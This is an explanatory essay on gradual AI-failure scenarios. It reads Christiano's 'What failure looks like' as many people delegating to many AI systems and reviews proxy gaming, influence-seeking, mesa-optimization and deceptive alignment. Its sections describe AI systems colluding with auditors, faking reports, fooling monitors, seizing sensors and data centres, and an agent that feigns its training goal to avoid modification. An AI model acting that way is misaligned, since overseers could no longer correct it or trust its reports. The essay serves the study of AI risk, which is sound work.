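# The 2019 stories of gradual AI failure, read as many people delegating to many AI systems

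## Counting who delegates to whom

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence studies how advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For years, its standard scenario centred on one machine. In 2019, several writers described a scenario in which people hand more and more of their work and decisions to AI, and society as a whole gradually loses control without any one machine seizing power. The best known of these accounts is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In mid-2020, Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley and David Krueger of Mila in Montreal published a report that classifies relations between people and AI by how many people delegate tasks to how many systems. The 2019 stories look like early descriptions of the case in which many people delegate to many AI systems. This reading is an interpretation, since none of the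 2019 texts uses the report's terms, and it may fit some of the stories better than others.

### The single machine

Christiano's post began with the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He judged that failure would probably look different. The best-known version of the older picture is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced the book's argument to an assumption that superintelligent AI would arrive through a sudden jump in the abilities of one system. Such a jump would let a single AI gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it. It would also rule out correcting the AI's goals by trial and error, and it would make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which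 an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Without the jump, other AI systems of nearly equal strength could oppose the leading one, and weaker systems would try to deceive people early on, fail, and reveal the problem.

Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the worry about AI with the wrong goals. A summary in the comments under Adamczewski's essay points out that their argument depends on a gap between AI systems and humans, whereas the older one needed a gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest. The number of powerful AI systems was therefore central to the older argument, but it may not matter in the newer one.

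This debate often uses two of Bostrom's terms, "singleton" and "multipolar". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. In a multipolar world, several opposing agencies hold significant power. Neither definition depends on the number of AI systems. Bostrom allowed that a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and a world with one ruler could run on a million separate AI systems.

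We also can't infer the number of AI systems involved from how fast a catastrophe unfolds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) later named the two paces "decisive" (abrupt) and "accumulative" (a build-up of smaller, connected disruptions), but a single system could wear down human control over decades, and a thousand systems could wreck something in an afternoon.

### Four kinds of delegation

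*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which humans who want something done give responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger chose this framing so that their arguments would not depend on AI systems having a perspective of their own. The humans are the agents, and they stay accountable for what they hand over. They call a person or institution that hands over a task a "stakeholder", though "delegator" is a plainer word.

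Counting delegators and systems gives four kinds, with the number of humans always first. The examples are illustrations, not Critch and Krueger's own.

| Kind | Delegators | AI systems | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| single/single | one | one | A commuter lets a navigation app choose the way home |
| single/multi | one | several | A warehouse company runs a fleet of robots |
| multi/single | several | one | The residents of a block of flats share one automatic heating controller |
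| multi/multi | several | several | Rival investment firms run their own trading programs on the same exchange |

Even these small cases can go wrong in different ways. The commuter's app can misread the destination. The heating controller can work perfectly and still leave half the building unhappy, because the residents want different temperatures and somebody has to decide whose preference to follow.

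Critch and Krueger built the scheme to organise 29 directions for technical research, and their report catalogues risk scenarios in a different way. Using the four kinds of delegation to sort stories of catastrophe goes beyond that original purpose, and it requires some care about what counts as one delegator or one AI system.

### One bank, 1,000 copies

Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single delegator if it is aligned and organised well enough internally that an AI system could model it as a single human. They leave open, as a research question, when a real institution meets that standard.

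AI systems are counted by "operational separation". The paper deliberately defines an AI system loosely, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. For counting, several units are several systems if they run on physically or virtually separate computing hardware, with a lot of communication inside each unit (between its sensors, processors and actuators) and relatively little between units.

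Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, some to vet loan applications, some to answer customers and some to look for fraud. If the board sets a policy and every department's instructions follow from it, a copy could treat the whole bank as one person with one set of wishes, so the bank counts as one delegator. But if the lending department earns bonuses for loan volume, the risk department wants fewer defaults, and each writes the instructions for its own copies, the copies work for two parties with conflicting aims. A regulator would still see one bank, but there is a fair case for counting two delegators under Critch and Krueger's rule.

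The copies are identical, but that doesn't affect how the rule counts them. If each runs in its own virtual machine, sees only its own customer's file and passes on a one-line verdict, the bank has 1,000 systems. If all of them constantly read from and write to a large shared memory, the bank has something closer to one system with 1,000 parts. Many cases in between are unclear, because the rule sets no threshold for "relatively" high or low communication.

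Critch and Krueger say that treating the whole fleet as one agent would hide the hard part, which is to balance the autonomy of the units against the working of the group and to divide responsibilities among them. They point to a standard mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which *n* units share a single reward *R*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). The reward depends on the state of the world *s* and on the actions of all the units, but each unit has to choose its own action based on its own observations. In the bank, a copy that approves a sensible loan to a builder may have no way of knowing that 300 other copies have just approved similar loans in the same town. The bank is then dangerously exposed to one local housing market, even though there is only one delegator and every copy has followed its instructions.

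The rule has a weakness in the other direction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model will accept a new type of forged document. If the 1,000 copies erred independently, the chance that they would all accept the forgery would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But the copies share their internal parameters and, within a department, their instructions. In the extreme case, they all accept the forgery or all reject it, so the chance that every copy fails is the full 1%, even if they never exchange a message. The average number of copies fooled is ten in both cases. Counting 1,000 systems therefore makes sense when planning how to divide up the bank's work, but the number is closer to one when assessing the risk of a common failure. Critch and Krueger allow that both views of a group of units can be useful in some situations.

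If ten banks rent the same model from one supplier, the case becomes multi/multi, with ten delegators and perhaps 10,000 systems that all have the same blind spots. It is unclear whether the supplier, which can change every copy overnight, counts as an eleventh delegator.

### How one becomes many

Critch and Krueger think that single/single delegation to a powerful system would not last. A laboratory that has just built such a system might be its only delegator at first, but outsiders will want to own it or share control of it because it could do so much. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never quite expected to succeed and so didn't settle the matter beforehand. Either development would turn one delegator into several. The number of systems would grow too, because the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what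 the system can do have intellectual and commercial reasons to replicate it. Each buyer and each rival is also a new delegator.

The report calls this conclusion the multiplicity thesis: soon after people learn how one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for others to acquire a share of control, for someone to replicate the system's abilities, or both.

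This is a claim about incentives, and a strong enough actor could thwart them. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up. A laboratory in that position could refuse to sell copies, hold off its rivals and ignore the outsiders, although its own staff might still quarrel. The thesis is much more plausible if progress is gradual and nobody gets far ahead, as in the sort of world Christiano had in mind. It also doesn't rule out a later singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, and a period with many actors could well come first.

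### Whether the crowd needs its own solutions

Suppose researchers solve the single/single problem, so that anyone with a powerful AI system can get it to do what they want. Critch and Krueger describe two views of what happens next.

On the optimistic view, people and institutions can manage the rest by non-technical means, as they have with other technologies. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, has created and governed the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus.

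The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate unless somebody had already prepared technical solutions for the many-to-many case. Critch and Krueger's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within the hour. They attribute it to the automated trading systems of competing parties. They argue that if AI greatly widens the range of ways algorithms interact, unexpected interactions could have much larger effects and be hard to foresee in detail. They also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution might also rise rapidly if the industries that speed up most are dirty, and attempts to seize power by force might increase.

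The examples differ in how much time people had to respond. Governments had 14 years between the discovery about CFCs and the treaty, while traders in the May 2010 flash crash had minutes. The crash is only modest evidence for pessimism about catastrophe, since the market recovered the same afternoon, but it does show that programs with different owners can produce a shock that none of the owners intended.

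Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will turn out right, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to work on the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers. Critch was less neutral in a podcast about the report. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes on the episode, Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from externalities (harms that fall on people outside a transaction) created by multiple AI systems and competing stakeholders, where industry has no natural incentive to deal with the problem.

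### When the machine does as its owner wants

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a system to serve its delegator. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined an AI *A* as aligned with an operator *H* when *A* is trying to do what *H* wants it to do. This definition, now usually called intent alignment, concerns motive, not competence. If *A* buys apples because it believes *H* likes them, *A* is aligned even though *H* prefers oranges. An aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake. Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise", and that "what H wants" was harder to define than "trying".

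Critch and Krueger emphasize the human side of delegation. In their account, successful delegation requires people to understand how a system works and what it will do (comprehension), to convey what it should do (instruction), and to keep or regain control when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down.

Christiano's definition contains one *A* and one *H*, which makes it a single/single definition. It can be extended to groups in more than one way. If *H* is a divided institution, there may be no fact about what *H* wants. If there are many pairs of *A* and *H*, every system may be trying to do what its own delegator wants while the combined result is one that all the delegators hate. Christiano's and Critch's views differ mainly on whether this second possibility is a serious route to catastrophe or a nuisance that well-served delegators would notice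 and fix. *What failure looks like* starts from a different problem, that of AI systems that are not trying to do what their delegators want. Christiano presented its two problems as the most important ones *if* people fail to solve intent alignment, and in replies to comments he set aside several other AI dangers as different problems.

### Questions for each story

A story can mention any number of companies, governments and machines without the numbers doing any work in it. These questions help to tell whether they do:

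1. Who delegates? Writers on AI risk are often vague about this. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano spoke of 100 billion AI "employees" to whom "you" delegate all the work, which is precise about the systems and leaves open whether "you" is a company, a country or everybody.
2. To how many systems, by the test of operational separation, and how alike are they?
3. Does each system obey its delegator, in the sense of trying to do what that delegator wants?
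4. Would the failure still happen with only one delegator? Would it still happen with only one system?

The last pair matters most for reading the stories as many people delegating to many AI systems. If the same disaster could happen with one owner and one system, having many of each may make it more likely or harder to stop, but did not cause it.

In the flash crash, competing firms delegated to many separate programs. Critch and Krueger do not report that any program disobeyed its owner. The crash needed several programs, because a single program would have had no others to set off. Whether it needed several owners is harder to judge. One firm that owned every program would have had good reason to stop them from driving prices down against each other. But Critch and Krueger warn that large numbers of interacting machines can fail to coordinate even when they all serve one human or institution,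 and a firm that learned what its programs were doing only after the fact could have had much the same crash.

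## Christiano's first story: measurable goals slowly displace human control

Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a society that loses control of its future while most of its statistics improve. People give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, the systems get very good at reaching those goals, and what people actually want has less and less effect on what happens. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The post's second story is about AI systems that seek influence.

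### Why measurable goals win

Christiano gives the example of a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that should lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods work because the campaigner soon finds out whether they have succeeded. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether the help was good, so the helper has to understand the question and know why the advice will lead to a good outcome.

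Many other goals have a similar counterpart that is easier to measure. A survey can record how satisfied people say they are with their lives, but it can't easily establish whether they live well. A bank statement shows someone's wealth on paper, which may differ from the resources that person can really control.

Institutions already favour the measurable half of each pair. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap, because it can search through huge numbers of strategies and actions when there is a way to measure which ones did better. At present, people strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. That influence will shrink if reasoning honed by trial and error improves much faster than human reasoning, even if human reasoning doesn't get worse.

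Christiano later explained to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, that the systems in the story understand perfectly well what they are doing. "Trial and error" describes how people choose among the systems, by looking at results without knowing how any of them work inside.

### Four institutions and their proxies

People will try to use this power by building proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things they care about. Christiano gave four cases in which the proxies eventually stop matching the real goals. He described the proxies and how they fail but left most of the delegators and bystanders implicit, so the table's columns for those two groups are inferred.

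| Case | Delegator | Work handed to AI | Proxy, and how it fails | Affected people who delegated nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Managers, on behalf of shareholders | Running the business, including marketing and lobbying | Profit, which eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft | Consumers, and everyone who relies on the regulators |
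| Investors | Shareholders who want to use their profits to change the world | Advice on how to do it | The investor's impression of having had an impact, which advisers produce without the impact | The people whom the money should have helped |
| Law enforcement | Police chiefs and city governments | Policing and the handling of complaints | Few complaints and a reported sense of security, which the police achieve by hiding failures and coercing citizens | Residents, especially victims whose complaints disappear |
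| Legislation | Legislators | Drafting laws and presenting them to the public | The appearance of solving problems, which grows as people lose the ability to perceive the problems | Constituents, who elected the legislators but chose none of the systems |

The investor case differs from the others because the person who delegates is also the person deceived. It requires only one investor and one adviser. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano described his default picture of the future in similar terms, as a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that nothing ever really happens, and who can't work out what is going on or whom to hold accountable.

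In the corporate case, it is less clear that the system has disobeyed anyone. A shareholder who wants only money, and doesn't care where it comes from, gets what they want when the company's AI steals from its customers. Christiano presented the story as a failure of intent alignment, which implies that the delegators wanted something better than the number they asked for. That is plausible for a police chief who wants less crime, but less so for some shareholders.

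### An invented police force

A made-up example shows how a proxy can work well for years and then fail. Suppose a police force splits 10 units of effort between preventing crime (*p*) and suppressing complaints (*s*). The city scores the force on how few complaints it receives. Each unit of prevention adds 1 to the score and each unit of suppression adds 3, so the score is *p* + 3*s*. The force's true value to residents is *p* − *s*, because suppression harms them.

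Since *p* = 10 − *s*, the score is 10 + 2*s* and the true value is 10 − 2*s*. Each unit of effort moved from prevention to suppression therefore adds 2 to the score and subtracts 2 from the true value. Moving all 10 units raises the score from 10 to 30 and lowers the true value from 10 to −10. A system that tries small changes and keeps those that raise the score will end up at *s* = 10, even if nobody told it to suppress anything.

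Now suppose that before the force had AI, its officers were bad at suppressing complaints, and a unit of suppression added only 0.5 to the score. The score was then *p* + 0.5*s*, and the best way to raise it was to spend all 10 units on prevention. The city had a good measure and good reason to trust it. The measure fails once better technology pushes the return on suppression above 1, and its good record up to that point gives no warning. (The real change would be less abrupt than in this linear example, because the easiest complaints to suppress would go first.)

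CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is a real counterpart to the invented example. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, used it as a precedent for Christiano's story. CompStat influences officers' promotion and pay, and officers under pressure to improve the figures misreported crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to increase recorded activity. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast and concluded only that CompStat plausibly left cities less safe than they would have been without it. If the officers were right, crime still fell a lot, so the proxy exaggerated a real improvement. Christiano's story requires a proxy that rises while things get worse, as it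 does in the invented example.

Now suppose a neighbouring district has a second police force, and the two forces share a budget of 20 units of effort. Force A never suppresses complaints, and force B spends all its effort suppressing them. Each starts with 10 units, and every year after that, each force's share of the budget equals its share of the previous year's total score.

| Year | Effort of A | Effort of B | Score of A | Score of B | Combined true value |
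|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 45 | −10 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 54 | −16 |

Neither force changes its behaviour in these three years, but residents of the two districts are worse off each year because the money goes to the force that serves them badly. The second delegator also limits what an honest police chief can do. A chief with no rival can accept a score of 10 and carry on preventing crime, but the chief of force A has to copy force B or let force A shrink.

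The rivalry has this effect only because of the funding rule. A government above both forces could remove the pressure by paying them equally, but countries have no such government above them. Christiano expected that some states might "really put on the brakes" and would then quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

### Why repairs stop working

People will notice many of these failures, and for a while they can improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. In the police example, the city could hire auditors who catch a fraction *q* of suppression, and deduct 5 points for every unit they catch. A unit of suppression would then add 3 − 5*q* to the score on average. If the auditors catch more than 40% of it, suppression adds less to the score than prevention does, and the force goes back to preventing crime.

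The repair works only while the auditors can keep up. As suppression methods become more complicated, human auditors will miss more, and the city will have to automate the audits too, choosing the auditing systems by some measurable result, such as how rarely a scandal comes to light afterwards. If *q* drops to 0.2, a unit of suppression adds 2 to the score, and the force again scores highest by spending everything on suppression, with a score of 20 and a true value of −10. Christiano's general point was that fixing proxies will itself become too hard for human reasoning, so people will do it by trial and error, with another proxy as the target.

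In the AXRP interview, Christiano compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. If the employee fakes some numbers to get through this week's review, the employer can start judging the work over a month. That fixes the problem, and extending the period further fixes most of the later ones. The remaining problems always lie beyond the longest period anyone has checked, or are more elaborate than anything anyone has seen. He thought this would make it hard to persuade people to stop, because the fix would have worked every time. The danger comes when people can check on AI systems only through other AI systems that also optimize only for a good review.

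Christiano (2021) worked this out in much more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" refers to the goal on which developers train a system. The systems in this story learn to pursue that goal, which is roughly to make everything look good to humans who judge it with AI help, but the goal itself is flawed.

The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories and warehouses, choose investments and design drones. Soon nobody can evaluate their plans, so people judge them by results. There are some early accidents. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, one side's drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages from it so that everything looks fine. Developers fix these problems by penalising results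 that later turn out to be false, adding more sensors and auditing the auditors.

These fixes work for a long time. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have. People could still shut the system down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and the AI systems can show the US government good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Watchdog systems warn of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, so people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. In the end, machines take over the sensors and the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports still show that all is well.

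Christiano didn't offer this story as his main prediction. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also told a commenter that every machine in the story is misaligned.

The number of delegators matters at one point in this plot, when the United States and China each refuse to stop alone, but it doesn't cause the sensors to fail. A single world government that judged its machines the same way would have had a better chance to pause, but if it hadn't paused, its sensors would have failed just as badly.

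In the 2019 version, there may be no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Eventually, Christiano wrote, "large-scale attempts to fix the problem are themselves opposed" by millions of optimizers with simple goals. Many people would sense that something was off and might support reform, though in a poorly directed way. Educated elites would have real grounds for disagreement, because people would be getting richer and it would be fair to ask whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of corrupt officials or the shareholders of public companies.

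### What AI adds to an old problem

Tobias Baumann, another AI risk researcher, pointed out in the comments on *What failure looks like* that organisations chased numbers long before machine learning, and asked why powerful AI should make the problem worse. He thought that current machine learning struggles with hard-to-measure goals, but that a more general intelligence should be able to overcome this limitation. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or that pick whatever they predict will work. He agreed that advanced AI need not be better at measurable goals than at others, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming the problem would in some sense require solving alignment.

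The story therefore depends on how people build AI. Christiano's gap should widen if developers keep selecting systems by measurable results. But if they find a way to train systems on what people really mean, the problem may get no worse than it is in human institutions, as Baumann argues.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected Part I to be "solved by default". He thought the story assumes that human reasoning will stay about as powerful as it is now, whereas he expected people to naturally use AI to improve it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* partly answers him by describing people who have extremely capable AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but whose understanding still improves far too slowly to keep up with the automated economy. Shah's hope therefore depends on whether human reasoning can improve fast enough to keep up, and on whether people can tell if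 a tutor is improving their reasoning, which is itself a hard-to-measure goal, or only making them feel well informed.

Ngo read Part I as a story about narrow AI tools, without general abilities or plans of their own, that competitive pressure forces institutions to adopt. He found that story implausible. A tool that could hide a police force's failures from every survey, despite the efforts of creative human opponents, would need general reasoning about the world, which would make it the misaligned agent of older arguments about AI risk. Ngo also doubted that the competitive pressure was strong enough. The biggest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and politicians often ignore economists' advice on how to raise GDP, even though GDP is easy to measure. He expected the efforts of millions of optimizers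 with different goals to mostly cancel out.

Christiano answered that measurable goals will become easier to pursue than others, so the organisations and people who pursue them will succeed more often and control a growing share of resources. Force B in the police example gains its share in this way. He said he had never meant to limit the story to narrow or non-agentic systems, and that he wasn't predicting fiercer competition. Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that section.

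Ngo and Christiano then debated a narrower question, how well slower checks would catch misaligned systems. Ngo distinguished the feedback used to train a system, which has to be easy to collect, from the much slower checks developers can run after release. Whole academic fields might spend years studying an important system's effects, and a system trained only on the easily collected feedback would have had no practice in fooling those researchers. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that also do well on the slow checks, so that those checks would become a target too. He imagined developers training a system on human judgments made after a week and checking it with judgments made after a year, when they cared about judgments made after 100 years. Even in that case, which he considered much better than the real one, he saw a significant chance of building systems that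 passed the one-year check but didn't keep working indefinitely. Ngo thought a system would need to be badly misaligned to pass the one-year check by deception. Neither had experiments that could settle the matter, but Ngo ended up much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument.

### Measurements in current models

Since then, researchers have measured small versions of the effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages. Another AI model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred, and the training reinforced the majority's choice. In one version of the training, the model also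 learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and a separate model checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

The clearest result came from Qwen's social media posts. After the training with comments, they beat the untrained model's posts in 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Across both models and five kinds of harm, the rate of harm rose in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became somewhat more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. More lying also doesn't always win more customers. Misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27% of Qwen's sales pitches, but the pitches were hardly more successful than before. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from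 two different ways of training Llama.

The simulated audience predicted real people's preferences fairly well in at least one setting. When human participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions, they preferred a trained Llama model's description in 520 (56.2%). Still, these were small models in artificial markets, and most of their messages were harmless.

The experiment also suggests that the story may need only one delegator. During training, the competing messages came from the same model, although El and Zou present the experiment as a study of competition. A single company with no rival could produce the same drift by testing two drafts of each advertisement and keeping the more popular one.

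Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them find out what is true has a counterpart in how people use chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replaced users' value judgments, or involved users handing over decisions that depended on their values. In some conversations, people asked what to write to a romantic partner across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send the answers word for word. A few users later said "it wasn't me" or otherwise expressed regret about such messages.

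Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were leaving feedback.

In the finding closest to Christiano's argument, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations flagged as moderate or severe more often than to conversations in general. Human feedback is still central to training AI assistants, so a developer that simply trained its assistant to earn more approval could encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores possible answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. They note that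 users' high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case approval would be a better proxy than it looks. The study mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over society.

### How long the whimper lasts

A slow loss of control is only a catastrophe if people can't reverse it, and Christiano's post said little about why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five reasons:

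- Companies and governments that give up the flawed systems fall behind those that keep them.
- Influential people who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- The measurable results look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist change, because it would lower their scores.

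Only the first of these requires several delegators. A single government could become dependent on its AI systems, be misled by its own good statistics or meet resistance from the systems. Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought dependency and resistance were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck and the other three mattered less. A later comment quotes Christiano giving a similar answer. He thinks the problem becomes permanent mainly through misaligned AI systems that seek power.

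Clarke's best historical comparison involves several parties. In the 19th century, Māori tribes sold land to the British in exchange for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, but their combined sales gave the British the land from which settlers came to dominate the country. Relations were mostly peaceful at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. By the time British and Māori interests had clearly diverged, the British could impose their will by confiscation and war.

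That example ended in violence, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained that Christiano's wording hid a similar ending. He pointed to a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews took the first story to be about human irrelevance and didn't mention a military takeover. Shulman thought that every army that mattered would be robotic by then, and that AI systems with the wrong goals would end up controlling them and even a united humanity couldn't resist.

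Christiano thought the Vox article described Part I more accurately than Part II. He didn't expect robot armies to be a short-term concern in the first story, because developers could probably train AI systems to avoid anything as obvious as killing people. For example, they could reward a system for actions that should lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine even after things had gone badly wrong. But he conceded that Part I was "misleading" because it covers the last period in which people could still have prevented the disaster, and that period might seem short to an onlooker. He thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year, mostly because technological progress would be so fast by then. He considered the story's last sentence, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its values as one force among many, the most misleading part.

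Shulman doubted that the middle stage could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. The only stable mixture Shulman could imagine required several centres of power. For instance, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control, and the two kinds of state might coexist. In that case, having many delegators would preserve human control in part of the world.

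Clarke left open how bad the final state would be. The possibilities ranged from the slow extinction of humanity to a world much better than today's, where people had corrected the proxies enough to capture most of what they value but still missed much of what the future could have offered. The concession to Shulman makes the milder outcomes look less likely, because they depend on the slow phase lasting.

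### Across the world or inside one laboratory

Christiano's first story is a clear case of many-to-many delegation. Companies, investors, police forces, legislatures and states all hand their work to AI systems, and millions of these systems pursue different measurable goals. But at the start of *What failure looks like*, he wrote that such broad use of AI becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were fast enough, he expected essentially the same basic problems, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world".

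In that version, the laboratory's management might be the only delegator. It would judge its systems by test scores and progress reports, and once the work became too complicated to follow, it would use other systems to check them. The scores would diverge from what the managers valued, just as they do for a single police force. If the managers were far enough ahead of their rivals, they would face no pressure from them and could stop whenever they understood that something was wrong. But they would have trouble finding out, because all their information would come through the systems they were trying to check.

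The number of systems is also less certain than "millions of optimizers" suggests. In the AXRP interview, Christiano said that training one very large model and using it many times is often cheaper than training many smaller ones, which could leave AI development to a few very large firms. Police forces and companies might then run separate copies of the same few models and share their blind spots, like the ten banks that rent from one supplier.

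## Christiano's second story: systems that seek influence

Part II of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that have some goal other than their assigned work, and do that work well because it brings them influence. The story ends in a sudden breakdown, which Christiano called "going out with a bang". In his first story, the systems pursue the goals that people measure, and the failure comes from people measuring the wrong things.

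Christiano uses "influence" broadly. When a Vox article took it to mean social influence, he said that he counted control of the military as a central example. His story concerns any pattern that tends to expand its own power, such as an organism, a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large, complex system, it tends to dominate that system unless competition or deliberate effort holds it back.

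### How training could produce influence-seekers

Machine learning tries huge numbers of policies (ways of turning inputs into actions), keeps the ones that score well and refines them. Christiano expected this search to eventually find policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve particular goals.

Some of those goals may be ones nobody asked for. In a later comment, Christiano gave the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that it needs a good score to get them, since developers use high-scoring policies and discard or alter the others. It would then do the assigned task as well as it could, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish it from a policy that simply wanted to do the task.

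Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such policies. A wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target, so influence-seekers may be more common among the possible policies. But training gradually modifies policies that already do well, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any influence-seeker is sophisticated enough to score well. If that policy still misunderstands its goal slightly, though, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score just as much as a slightly better understanding would. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

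The commenter John Maxwell applied the argument to a real AI system that played a boat-racing game. Because its reward was badly specified, the system had learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. Maxwell asked why, if influence is so useful, the system didn't finish the race properly to fool its designers into leaving the game on, so that it could collect power-ups forever.

Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises "by virtue of selection" within the training process, with randomness at the lowest level. Nobody has to assign a bad goal for this to happen. He was less worried about a system that is given a goal and works out that influence is the best way to achieve it. The paperclip policy also treats influence as a means, but its goal came from the search, not from its developers.

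### A learned goal

Three months after Christiano's post, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this idea a more exact vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and the score it uses to choose between policies the base objective. The trained network may itself search through possible plans for the ones that best meet some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective.

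Developers then have two problems. Outer alignment, the subject of Christiano's first story, means making the base objective match what they want. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and it can fail even if the base objective is perfect.

For example, suppose developers train a system to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it will score equally well either way. Developers would see which it had learned only when it entered a maze with a blue door and a red object.

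The red-seeking system isn't hiding anything, so it isn't a case of "deceptive alignment". Hubinger and colleagues reserve that term for a system that pursues the base objective only because doing so protects a different goal. They list three conditions for it. The system's goal must extend beyond the next time training modifies it, the system must understand that a selection process favours a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

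They illustrate the incentive with an agent that crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it goes to A on every later run, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three.

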